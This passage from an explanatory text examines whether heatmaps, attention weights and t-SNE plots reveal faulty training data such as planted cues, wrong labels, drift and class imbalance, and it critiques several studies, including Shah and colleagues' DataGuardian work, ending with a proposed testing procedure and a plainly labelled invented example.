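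To test whether heatmaps reveal wrong labels, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels. They then compared the resulting network's heatmaps for mislabelled pictures with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two was 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method, so the heatmaps hardly revealed the errors. This is unsurprising, since a dog is in the same place in the picture whatever its label.

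In a user study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
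|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the background network did not highlight what they expected, but the ratings varied widely and some participants still recommended the network. With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same as for the sound network. Participants rejected the network with wrong labels more firmly, but they relied far more on its predictions than on the heatmaps.

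This result is less encouraging than the experiment with wolves and huskies, in which explanation images helped students notice the snow. The two studies tested different things. A person can notice that a network uses the background and still be unsure whether that makes it unfit for sale.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Someone looking for faults may not know which misleading cue to look for, and the images they inspect may not contain it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation with three planted cues: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The tasks were to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds.

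Each cue appeared in only one class. To check whether a network relied on it, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

They then compared the heatmaps using SSIM. The table gives their results for the hospital tag with two of the four heatmap methods. A useful method would have a high value in the first column and low values in the other two.

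| Task and method | Faulty network's map matches tag | Sound network's map matches tag | Similarity of both networks' maps without tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Bone age, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Knees, gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Knees, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Dog breeds, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

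The second column is the most worrying because the sound networks ignored the tag, yet their heatmaps matched it almost as well as those of the faulty networks. For dog breeds, the sound network's plain gradient maps matched the tag better than the faulty network's did. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

The third column is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal the cue when it is absent from the image. That fits guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed similar. But the researchers call values of 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, so the two networks' gradient maps did differ. We can't tell from the score whether the cue caused this difference, because any two separately trained networks may produce different maps.

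They also ran a user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Only some participants were told about possible misleading cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores for named concepts (from a method called TCAV), the most influential training images, or only the predictions. The table shows their median recommendations on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
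|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Heatmaps made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty network (a median of 3, compared with 4 for predictions alone), but did not lead them to reject it, even when they knew what kinds of cue to look for. Only participants who knew about the cues and also saw concept scores rejected it. Concept scores require someone to name the cue in advance, so they can't reveal a new one.

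### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute how the 2022 study measured success. When they applied its measures to artificial heatmaps, a map of pure noise had an SSIM of 0.965 for matching a known cue, close to the 1.000 of a perfect map. A high SSIM is therefore hard to interpret without a random map for comparison.

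Researchers have proposed training a second classifier to decide from a heatmap whether a network relies on a particular cue. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30 of each kind. Guessing would be right half the time.

Both datasets consisted of simple computer-generated shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right for 72% to 83% of heatmaps on the first dataset and 99% to 100% on the second. On the second dataset, it did nearly as well with images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the cue's class. Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the cue in the heatmaps for those images. On the first dataset, the classifier's accuracy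 on such images was only 59% to 69%.

So heatmaps can contain more information about a cue than people can see in them. But the classifier was trained on 70 networks with this same cue, and anyone who could train those networks would already know what the cue was. The experiment does not show that a classifier could recognise a cue that was absent from its training data.

### A white square in the corner

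None of these tests with planted cues included Grad-CAM, but *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a small one that does. The first network was trained on 300 photographs of cats and 300 of cars. The second was trained on the same photographs, but with a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner of every car picture. The second network's accuracy was 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% without it, while the first network's was 83.5% with the square and 86.5% without it. The table shows how often the brightest point of a heatmap fell where the square was, or would have been.

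| Network and images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, marked images | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut network, marked images | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut network, unmarked images | 56% | 92% |

On the marked images, Grad-CAM distinguished the two networks perfectly. The original network's maps never peaked on the square, so a bright square alone does not attract the peak.

The results for the unmarked images are harder to explain, because Grad-CAM peaked in the corner 92% of the time although no mark was there. The book suggests that the network still depends on that spot, which would make Grad-CAM the more sensitive detector. But the heatmap may instead be highlighting a place that had no effect on the answer.

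The design of the network makes this possible. It follows a pattern that ends with global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature map, and one linear layer. Suppose there are two feature maps, both with a weight of 1:

A₁ = [4, 5; 0, 0] and A₂ = [4, 0; 5, 0]

The largest value in each is 5, so the score is 10. The top left has no influence on it, and setting both of its values to zero would still leave a score of 10. In each map, the gradient is 1 at the largest value and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 0.25. Grad-CAM's heatmap is

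0.25 · A₁ + 0.25 · A₂ = [2, 1.25; 1.25, 0]

The Grad-CAM heatmap is brightest at the top left, the one position with high values that the network did not use. Draelos and Carin described this fault, and HiResCAM would give [0, 5; 5, 0] instead.

The plain gradient maps help to separate the two explanations. They peaked in the corner in 56% of the unmarked images, so the network was sensitive to the corner in those. In at least 36% of the images, Grad-CAM peaked in the corner but the gradient map peaked elsewhere, so the results don't show whether the corner mattered. Changing the corner of each unmarked image and measuring the effect on the score would show whether it did. Knowing how often the original network's maps peak there on unmarked images would also help.

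The heatmaps are useful for finding a fault in the data under either explanation. The square's location covers only about 2% of the image, so chance can't explain why 92% of the peaks fall there, and checking that corner of the training photographs would reveal the square. But the same heatmap may give a false reason for the network's answer to a particular unmarked photograph.

### Cues without a location

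The source tag, the padding and the white square each occupy a definite part of the image. A heatmap can confirm a suspected cue of this kind if the researcher also edits the cue and checks whether the model's score changes. For visible cues, Adebayo and colleagues recommend taking images that contain the suspected cue and making heatmaps for the class associated with it. Heatmaps are less reliable for discovering cues that nobody suspected. The clearest success, the discovery of the aeroplane padding, required sorting the heatmaps of a whole class.

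Heatmaps are least useful for cues that cover much of the image. In the 2022 study, all four heatmap methods and the concept scores did poorly at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. A heatmap that highlights the background does not show whether the network uses the blur or the objects there. A colour tint over the whole picture should be even harder to detect, because it isn't confined to one region.

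The hospital that took an X-ray can be a misleading cue. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

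Ranking the images by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. It was this high because, in the full dataset, about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we pick one image of each kind at random, ranking by hospital puts them in the right order in about 73% of cases. In another 25%, both come from the same hospital and a guess is right half the time, which gives a total of about 0.86. Within each hospital, the trained network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from telling the hospitals apart, which a separate network could do for more than 99.9% of the images from these two.

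Zech and colleagues also used a version of CAM to map which parts of an X-ray identified it as coming from the NIH. Many of the map's 49 grid positions counted as evidence for the NIH. To make individual features such as laterality markers stand out, they had to subtract the scores for the other hospitals and then the map's average. An ordinary heatmap would have shown evidence across much of the chest, which is also where a doctor would look for pneumonia.

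## A study that used all three methods to diagnose faulty training data

Shah and colleagues used attention weights, t-SNE and Grad-CAM in a study of how faulty training data affects neural networks for software engineering. They knew which networks had been trained on faulty data, so their results can help show whether the pictures reveal a known fault. The pictures are a small part of the study, and its main findings come from statistics on the networks' weights and gradients.

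### Clean and faulty versions of the data

The study covers three tasks, with a different picture for each:

| Task | Network | Datasets | Fault and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding security holes in C and C++ functions | LineVul, a transformer | Devign, BigVul | Label noise, attention weights |
| Detecting duplicate bug reports | DCCNN, a convolutional network | Eclipse, Hadoop | Concept drift, t-SNE |
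| Predicting defects in software | DeepJIT, a convolutional network | OpenStack, Qt | Class imbalance, Grad-CAM |

The researchers took clean and faulty versions of the data from earlier studies and made another version by leaving out preprocessing steps. Because two training runs on the same data can end with different weights, they trained each network 15 times on every version. With two datasets per task, this gave 30 networks for each fault and 30 for clean data. They then repeated the training on six more datasets and reported a total of 900 networks.

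This is much better evidence than a comparison of two individual networks, which might differ by chance. But a clean and a faulty version of a dataset may differ in more than one way. Shah and colleagues cite Croft and colleagues, who examined four vulnerability datasets and found duplicates as well as wrong labels. Duplicates made up between 17% and 99% of the entries. If someone cleans such a dataset by correcting labels and removing duplicates, either change could explain a difference between the networks.

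### What the weights and gradients showed

During training, the researchers recorded the weights, biases (constants that neurons add to their weighted sums) and gradients of every layer. These were gradients of the training loss, whereas Grad-CAM uses gradients of a class score. For each layer, the researchers calculated statistics such as the mean, variance and skewness, which measures how lopsided a set of values is. The table shows the clearest symptoms of the three faults that they later examined with pictures.

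| Fault | Symptom | Networks affected | Typical values, faulty data | Typical values, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise in code | Small weights | 26 of 30 | about 0.011 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Label noise in code | Unstable gradients | 22 of 30 | 10⁻⁹ to 10 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |
| Concept drift in bug reports | High variance of weights | 28 of 30 | 2.3 | 0.64 |
| Concept drift in bug reports | Skewed gradients | 23 of 30 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
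| Class imbalance in defect data | Gradients that shrink towards the input | 25 of 30 | by a factor of 10⁶ | by a factor of 10² |
| Class imbalance in defect data | Higher loss | 20 of 30 | about 1.5 times as high | – |

On the six additional datasets, each of the main symptoms appeared in 68% to 87% of the networks trained on faulty data and in 5% to 12% of those trained on clean data. Shah and colleagues found unstable gradients in 8% of the networks trained on clean code data, which contradicts their statement that some symptoms, including unstable gradients, occurred exclusively with faulty data.

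Different faults can also produce the same symptom. Unstable gradients appeared in 22 of the 30 code networks with label noise and in 16 of the 30 with class imbalance. The study at least counts how often each symptom appears in networks trained on clean data, but it gives no such count for its attention maps, t-SNE plots or Grad-CAM images.

### Attention weights and label noise

Label noise affected the code networks most, so the researchers compared LineVul's attention after training on correct and on noisy labels. They averaged the values over the 15 networks in each group. These are some of the tokens they list:

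| Dataset | Correct labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | uint16_t 88.9, uint64_t 86.9, le16_to_cpu 82.2 | CCIDBus 55.7, newline 54.2, static 50.8 |
| BigVul | rds6_inc_info_copy 87.4, faddr 86.2, laddr 85.7 | nl 41.7, int 37.7, newline 26.1 |

The type uint16_t holds a 16-bit integer, and le16_to_cpu converts such a number to the processor's byte order. Errors in operations like these can cause security holes. Shah and colleagues conclude that networks trained on correct labels focus on security-relevant code, while label noise makes a network's attention diffuse and reduces its ability to understand code.

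The first difficulty is the scale. Shah and colleagues call these numbers average attention weights, but a single weight can't exceed 1, so 88.9 must be a sum or a rescaled value. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, score LineVul's tokens by adding up the attention weights over all 12 heads of one layer. Column sums, which give the total attention a token receives from one head, average 1. How high 88.9 is therefore depends on what else the program adds up:

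| What the program adds up | Average score | 88.9 relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| One token in one head | 1 | 89 times |
| One token in the 12 heads of one layer | 12 | 7.4 times |
| Four tokens in the 12 heads of one layer | 48 | 1.9 times |
| One token in all 144 heads | 144 | 0.6 times |

The third row matters because LineVul's tokenizer splits rare words into pieces. It might split uint16_t into "uint", "16", "_" and "t", and a program that reports one score per word would then add up four columns. A name with nine pieces would score 108 on average, so if rds6_inc_info_copy has nine pieces, its score of 87.4 is below average. Long identifiers could therefore get the highest scores just because they are long. Length can't explain every entry, since faddr is short and also scored 86.2.

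Padding can raise the scores too. LineVul takes 512 tokens at a time, so programs pad shorter functions to that length. Normally no token can attend to the padding, but each padding token still has a row of attention weights that adds up to 1. If the program counts those rows, a function with 128 real tokens has the attention from 512 rows divided among those 128 tokens, and the average attention each one receives per head rises from 1 to 4. Tokens from short functions would then score higher than tokens from long ones, regardless of their labels.

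The scores may also not be based on sums. For example, if the researchers rescaled them so that the highest possible value is 100, they show only how the tokens rank.

A second problem is that the two columns of the first table list different tokens. To see the effect of label noise, we would need the score of uint16_t in the noisy networks and of the newline in the clean ones, but Shah and colleagues give neither. The newline's score matters more, because the newline may be an attention sink, which transformers trained on correct labels also have. If the newline also scores around 54 in the clean networks, label noise did not cause the high score, but if it scores 5, the difference needs explaining.

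They also decided which tokens were relevant after seeing the scores. They count "int" among the uninformative tokens of the noisy networks and "uint16_t" among the security-related tokens of the clean ones, although both are integer types. Someone who expected the opposite result could similarly have argued that "static" is security-related, because it affects how long a variable stays in memory and mistakes about that can be dangerous.

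### Comparing attention with the vulnerable lines

BigVul records which lines the developers changed to fix each security hole, so nobody has to judge by eye whether a token is relevant. Pintore and colleagues used these lines to measure how well the attention of LineVul and two other networks matches the location of the vulnerability. They added up the token scores in each line and rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. The correct score was 1 for vulnerable lines and 0 for all others. For each line, they took the smaller and the larger of the rescaled total and the correct score, then divided the sum of the smaller numbers by the sum of the larger ones. A perfect match gives 1, and a vulnerable function that the network misses counts as 0.

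LineVul found vulnerable functions with an F1 score of 0.91, but the match between its first-layer attention and the vulnerable lines was only 0.12, and 0.10 when integrated gradients replaced attention. Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines without a vulnerability drive most of the network's correct predictions.

The measure can be low even when the map ranks the vulnerable line first. Suppose a function has 20 lines, and the single vulnerable line gets the top score of 1 while the others get 0.3 each. The result is 1/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 0.15. A comparison with random line scores would show how much of the 0.12 is due to attention.

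They also trained LineVul on Devign, where according to earlier work only 24% of the functions labelled vulnerable really are. When they tested this network on BigVul, its F1 score was only 0.11. Yet its attention matched the vulnerable lines slightly better than that of the network trained on BigVul (0.128 compared with 0.121). If noisy labels drew attention away from vulnerable code, we would expect a worse match. The two training sets differ in more than their labels, so this doesn't refute Shah and colleagues, but it suggests that attention is a poor way to tell a network trained on bad labels from a good one.

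### t-SNE and concept drift

For the bug reports, the researchers chose concept drift because it produced symptoms in the most networks. They trained 30 networks on clean data and 30 on data with drift, and made t-SNE plots for two dense layers, which are layers in which every neuron receives input from all the neurons before it. In the plots for clean data, duplicates and non-duplicates are clearly separate. With drift, Shah and colleagues see fragmented clusters and an ambiguous decision boundary. As support they give the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the maps:

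| Layer | Clean data | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|
| First dense layer | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Second dense layer | 0.14 | 0.24 |

They interpret the higher values as a sign of noise in the features. But the values for different networks aren't directly comparable, because t-SNE tries to reproduce a different set of neighbour probabilities for each network.

In the table, a lower divergence does not always correspond to better-separated clusters. The second layer of the networks with drift has a lower divergence (0.24) than the first layer of the clean networks (0.26), yet Shah and colleagues describe its clusters as fragmented and those of the clean first layer as clearly separated.

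Averaging over 30 networks still helps, because it makes the gap less likely to be the result of one unusual run. To judge the gap, readers would also need to know how much the divergence varies between runs on the same data, and whether all the plots use the same number of points and perplexity.

It is also unclear what the dots represent. Shah and colleagues write in their method description that they applied t-SNE to the network's learned representations (its feature vectors), but in the results of the revised version they write that they plotted the weights of the dense layers. A plot of feature vectors has one dot per input, here presumably a pair of bug reports, and each dot can be coloured by its label. A plot of weights would have one dot per neuron, and neurons are not labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. The plots distinguish the two classes, so they most likely show feature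 vectors.

Even then, t-SNE plots can't show a decision boundary, because t-SNE doesn't use the weights that define it. To see the boundary, we can subtract the network's "not duplicate" score from its "duplicate" score for each pair of reports outside the training data. The network predicts a duplicate when the difference is positive. A histogram of the differences, with one colour per class and a line at zero, shows the boundary and how many pairs of each class lie on the wrong side.

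The plots also don't show that drift caused the poorer separation, because wrong labels or too little data could make clusters coloured only by class look just as fragmented. Concept drift is a change over time, so colouring the dots by report date would show it more directly. If old and new reports with the same label formed separate groups, that would at least suggest a change over time.

### Grad-CAM and class imbalance

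Class imbalance had the strongest effect in the defect data. Shah and colleagues trained 15 DeepJIT networks on a balanced version of each dataset and 15 on an imbalanced version, then compared their Grad-CAM values.

| Project | Imbalanced data, high values | Imbalanced data, low values | Balanced data, high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStack | audit_location_generator 0.9987, i62ce43a330d7ae94eda4 0.9962 | if 0.0023, return 0.0041 | xenapinfs-glance-integration 0.9923, regressions 0.9917, vendordata 0.9871 |
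| Qt | Q_OBJECT_FAKE 0.9976, qAsConst 0.9953 | nullptr 0.0037, delete 0.0052 | QObject 0.9934, override 0.9923, delete 0.9908 |

The researchers conclude that the imbalance led the networks to associate rare or project-specific names with defects, whereas the networks trained on balanced data learned what defects have in common across projects.

The Grad-CAM values aren't probabilities, though Shah and colleagues call them that. The usual rescaling puts at least one token at or near 1 in every map, however little that token affected the prediction. A value of 0.9987 doesn't mean that the token makes a defect 99.87% likely, or that it accounts for nearly all of the score.

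Here too, the researchers judged which tokens were relevant after seeing the heatmaps. With balanced data, the networks also gave high values to project-specific names, such as xenapinfs-glance-integration and vendordata. In the Qt data, the researchers count QObject as relevant and Q_OBJECT_FAKE as obscure. These choices may be reasonable, but a fair test would fix the list of relevant tokens before anyone sees the heatmaps.

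The revised version of the study adds a better comparison, with values for the same tokens in both kinds of network. For words such as "deprecationwarning" and "regressions", the values are about 0.99 with balanced data and 0.14 to 0.18 with imbalanced data. For i62ce43a330d7ae94eda4, they are 0.14 to 0.18 with balanced data and 1.00 with imbalanced data. So the heatmaps changed with the training data. But in this comparison basic programming words have values of 0.17 to 0.18 in both kinds of network, which is hard to reconcile with the value of 0.0023 for "if" elsewhere in the study.

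The token i62ce43a330d7ae94eda4 is the most promising clue in the three pictures. It looks like part of an identifier that a code review system assigns to a single change. Such an identifier contains no general information about defects, so a network that relies on it has probably memorised a training example. The researchers could test this by deleting all such identifiers from the data and checking whether the predictions change. Without that test, they can't rule out that the token's high value comes from the words next to it, because a filter in a convolutional text network covers several words at once.

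The networks trained on balanced data were not good at finding defects either. DeepJIT's precision on clean data was 19.4%, so about four out of five of its warnings were false alarms. Its F1 score was 31.3%, compared with 25.5% for networks whose gradients shrank towards the input. A network this inaccurate has learned little about what software defects have in common, even though the words it highlights may look sensible to a programmer.

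Shah and colleagues describe the defect data as metric-based, meaning it consists of measurements such as the number of lines of code. But all the Grad-CAM results are about words, so they don't show how class imbalance changes a network's use of those measurements.

### Three pictures of three different faults

The study used each method on a different fault, network and type of data, so the results cannot confirm one another. If attention weights and a t-SNE plot from the same network had both suggested label noise, their agreement might have been evidence of it. Here, an error in reading the attention weights would not affect the other two results and could not be detected from them.

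For the same reason, the study can't show whether people could use a picture to tell one fault from another. Class imbalance might produce the same attention to newlines as label noise. The researchers also chose the fault with the strongest effect each time, so the results provide little evidence about milder faults.

The revised version adds networks based on CodeBERT, a transformer trained on program code, for the bug reports and the defect data. Shah and colleagues could have combined attention weights and t-SNE plots to analyze these networks. They also planned to repeat all three visualizations on the six additional datasets, but they report only results about weights and gradients for those datasets.

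The study acknowledges part of the problem by listing the subjective interpretation of attention weights, t-SNE plots and Grad-CAM results among the threats to its validity. The researchers tried to reduce this subjectivity by following the practice of earlier studies and by using weight and gradient statistics as a second source of evidence. The statistics are the better safeguard because they show convincingly that the faulty data changed the networks, even if the pictures don't show how.

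### DataGuardian

Shah and colleagues used their findings to build DataGuardian, a program that looks for data faults while a network is training. It tracks the weights, biases and gradients of each layer and compares statistics such as their skewness with thresholds from the study or set by the user. It doesn't use visualizations. When it finds a problem, it can stop the training and suggest a cause.

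The researchers tested DataGuardian on CodeBERT-based networks with three datasets they had not used to set the thresholds. The table shows in how many of 15 runs it detected a training problem and identified the cause.

| Dataset | Faulty data | Missing preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Juliet (code) | 12 | 10 |
| Mozilla (bug reports) | 11 | 11 |
| JDT (defects) | 12 | 11 |

These are good results for an early prototype, but with only 15 runs, a count of 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%.

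A bigger gap is the lack of a false-alarm rate. A program that raised an alarm in every run would detect all 15 faulty ones. The figures for the clean networks allow a rough estimate. For each type of data, three main symptoms each appeared in 5% to 12% of the clean networks. If the symptoms occurred independently, a detector that reacted to any one of them would raise a false alarm in about 19% to 24% of clean runs. DataGuardian may do better, because users can set it to stop training only when a problem affects several layers.

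### Later work on the same detector

Shah and colleagues presented the study at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in April 2026. No one seems to have replicated it independently yet. The team has published its code and data, so other researchers could still find out how the attention scores arose and what score the newline gets in the clean networks.

In *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2025), Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski trained LineVul on BigVul and applied integrated gradients, a heatmap method, to the 937 vulnerable test functions that the model classified correctly. In 39% of these functions, at least one comment line had a positive score. Comments don't affect what a program does, so this suggested that LineVul was relying on a misleading cue, and the researchers followed up by changing the data.

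The researchers removed all comments from the dataset. Some functions labelled vulnerable were then identical to their repaired versions, because the developers had changed only a comment. Removing these functions reduced the number labelled vulnerable from 10,900 to 7,716. The heatmaps had led the researchers to many doubtful labels, but simply comparing the code before and after each repair would also have revealed them.

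Al Debeyan and colleagues also added repaired functions as examples of safe code, so that the network could not treat every memory operation as a sign of danger. After these changes, LineVul's F1 score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, and the share of truly vulnerable lines with a positive score rose from 62% to 68%. The gain may come partly from an easier test, because they evaluated the new network on the cleaned dataset. They also made the changes together, so the gain doesn't show how much the comments had mattered.

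The researchers inspected the functions that LineVul missed, and these pointed to a fault that no attention map could show, because a map covers only the tokens that the network receives. LineVul cuts off each function after 512 tokens, and they report that 69% of the vulnerable lines in BigVul come after that point. When they switched to a model that accepts longer inputs and doubled the limit to 1,024 tokens, the share of vulnerable functions found in the original dataset rose from 88% to 93%.

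## Combining the pictures with controls and direct checks of the data

A second picture that suggests the same fault adds evidence only if it could have come out differently from the first. Suppose a heatmap looks suspicious for 80% of faulty networks and 20% of sound ones. A suspicious heatmap then multiplies the odds that the network is faulty by 4. If a t-SNE plot has the same rates and its errors are independent of the heatmap's, two suspicious pictures multiply the odds by 16. But if the plot looks suspicious exactly when the heatmap does, the factor stays at 4.

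Two pictures can often be wrong for the same reason. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both give each feature map a single weight, so both can highlight a region the network did not use. Pictures that show different things about a network don't confirm each other either. In the study of pin sites, a network that relied on how the skin was lit could have produced both the heatmap and the two clusters.

Disagreement between two pictures does not show that one is wrong. Poolpol and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout did about equally well in deletion tests, although the two methods produced noticeably different maps for scans without lesions.

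A picture is stronger evidence if a prediction based on it holds when someone changes the data. The heatmaps of the horse photographs suggested that the classifier relied on the source tag, and adding the tag to a picture of a car made the classifier label it "horse". If the label had stayed the same, the researchers would have had to reject their reading of the heatmaps.

### How much equally accurate networks differ

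Training starts from random weights and usually processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 random seeds, and accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. According to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), the runs with the best test scores are no more accurate than other runs on new data from the same source.

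Heatmaps vary much more between networks than accuracy does. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet18 networks on ten ImageNet classes (Imagenette), with accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, they averaged the 30 heatmaps and divided the norm of this average by the norm of the pixels' standard deviations across the networks. A ratio below 1 means the differences between networks outweigh what the maps have in common. The table gives the average ratios for ResNet18.

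| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Plain gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.59 | 2.36 |

Grad-CAM was the most stable method, but part of its advantage may come from the ReLU, which removes negative values. Without them, maps can't cancel out when averaged, and even maps of random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of about 1.7. Woerl and colleagues also found pairs of networks whose last-layer Grad-CAM maps could lead a reader to different conclusions about the same photograph.

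In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) measured the differences by training a simple classifier to tell which of two networks a heatmap came from. Their consistency score is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. For networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, the score was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with integrated gradients. For several networks trained on handwritten digits, it was close to 0. This measure is strict because the classifier can tell the networks apart by a tiny difference that occurs in every map, even one nobody could see.

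Attention patterns also vary between training runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small language models up to 50 times each and matched every head with the most similar head in the same layer of each other run. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity of these best matches was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth, where 1 means identical attention patterns. The 0.70 probably overstates the stability, since it counts only the best match among eight candidates for each head. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token appeared at about the same point in training in every run, but often in different positions in the network. Comparing "head 3 in layer 5" of a clean and a faulty model may therefore mean comparing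 two heads with different functions.

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies from 84.4% to 85.9%. In each network, they calculated the distances between the last-layer vectors of 1,000 test images. On average, two networks shared only 44% of the variance in these distances. They shared 88% of the variance in the distances between class averages, so the networks differed mainly in how they arranged the images within each class. Changing only the starting weights reduced the agreement about as much as training on entirely different photographs of the same classes.

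### Why one network of each kind is not enough

Suppose we score a picture from one clean network and one faulty one, for example by the share of a heatmap's brightness that falls on the object. Let μ_c and μ_f be the average scores over many networks trained on clean and on faulty data. Each network deviates from its average by a random amount, ε_c or ε_f, with standard deviation σ. The difference we observe is

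(μ_c − μ_f) + (ε_c − ε_f)

The first bracket is the effect of the fault. The second is chance, with a standard deviation of √2 · σ, or about 1.4σ. One network of each kind gives us a single difference and no estimate of σ, so we can't separate the fault's effect from chance. Even if the fault has no effect, the faulty network will have the lower score about half the time. Scoring 1,000 images instead of one doesn't solve this, because it only measures the same two networks more precisely.

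With n networks of each kind, the difference between the averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), which is 0.45σ when n is 10. The spread within each group also gives an estimate of σ. If the fault has no effect, the probability that all ten clean networks score higher than all ten faulty ones is 1 in 184,756.

### A procedure for testing a suspected fault

These problems suggest the following procedure:

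1. State the suspected fault and what it should change, before making any pictures.
2. Prepare a clean and a faulty version of the data that differ only in this fault, which may not have been true of the data that Shah and colleagues used.
3. Train about ten networks on each version, each with its own random seed. If the fault is planted, plant it afresh for each network, so that the result doesn't depend on one particular set of errors.
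4. Fix the test images, the layer, the class and any settings such as perplexity in advance.
5. Score every picture by number. For features, calculate the separation from the vectors instead of the t-SNE plot. For attention, choose the tokens beforehand and report their scores in both groups.
6. Train control networks on shuffled labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did, to see which scores depend on what the labels mean.
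7. Repair the data, retrain and measure accuracy on new images with carefully checked labels.

### A worked example with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. A team has 50,000 photographs of ten bird species and suspects that many labels are wrong. Experts check the labels of 5,000 photographs chosen at random and find that 500 (10%) are wrong. The team trains ten networks on these 5,000 photographs with the original labels, ten with the corrected labels and ten with shuffled labels. It then scores all 30 networks on 1,000 other photographs with checked labels. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

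| Measure | Corrected labels | Original labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour label agreement | 0.93 (0.01) | 0.86 (0.02) | 0.30 (0.03) |
| Share of heatmap brightness on the bird | 0.71 (0.06) | 0.69 (0.06) | 0.66 (0.07) |

The gap in nearest-neighbour agreement is 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.055 to 0.085, which practically rules out random differences between training runs as the cause. A shortage of photographs can't explain the gap either, because both groups trained on the same ones. The wrong labels therefore caused it. But an agreement of 0.86 alone would not have revealed them, since unusually difficult photographs could produce the same value. If there had been no gap, the team could have concluded that the wrong labels had no large effect on the features, but not that the labels were correct, because the experts had counted the wrong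 ones.

The heatmap scores differ by 0.02, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.08, which rules out a large shift of the heatmaps from the bird to the background. This is not evidence that the labels are correct, because even the heatmaps from networks trained on shuffled labels had 0.66 of their brightness on the bird. If the share had been 0.45 with the original labels, the label errors might have been linked to the background, for example because one careless annotator had labelled all the photographs from one lake.

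The experts then correct the other 45,000 labels. Ten networks trained on all the corrected labels reach an average accuracy of 91.5%, compared with 88.0% for ten trained on the original labels, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points in each group. This shows that the wrong labels were reducing accuracy. If accuracy had not risen, the team would have had to look for another cause of the network's mistakes or question the experts' corrections.

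### Methods built to find wrong labels

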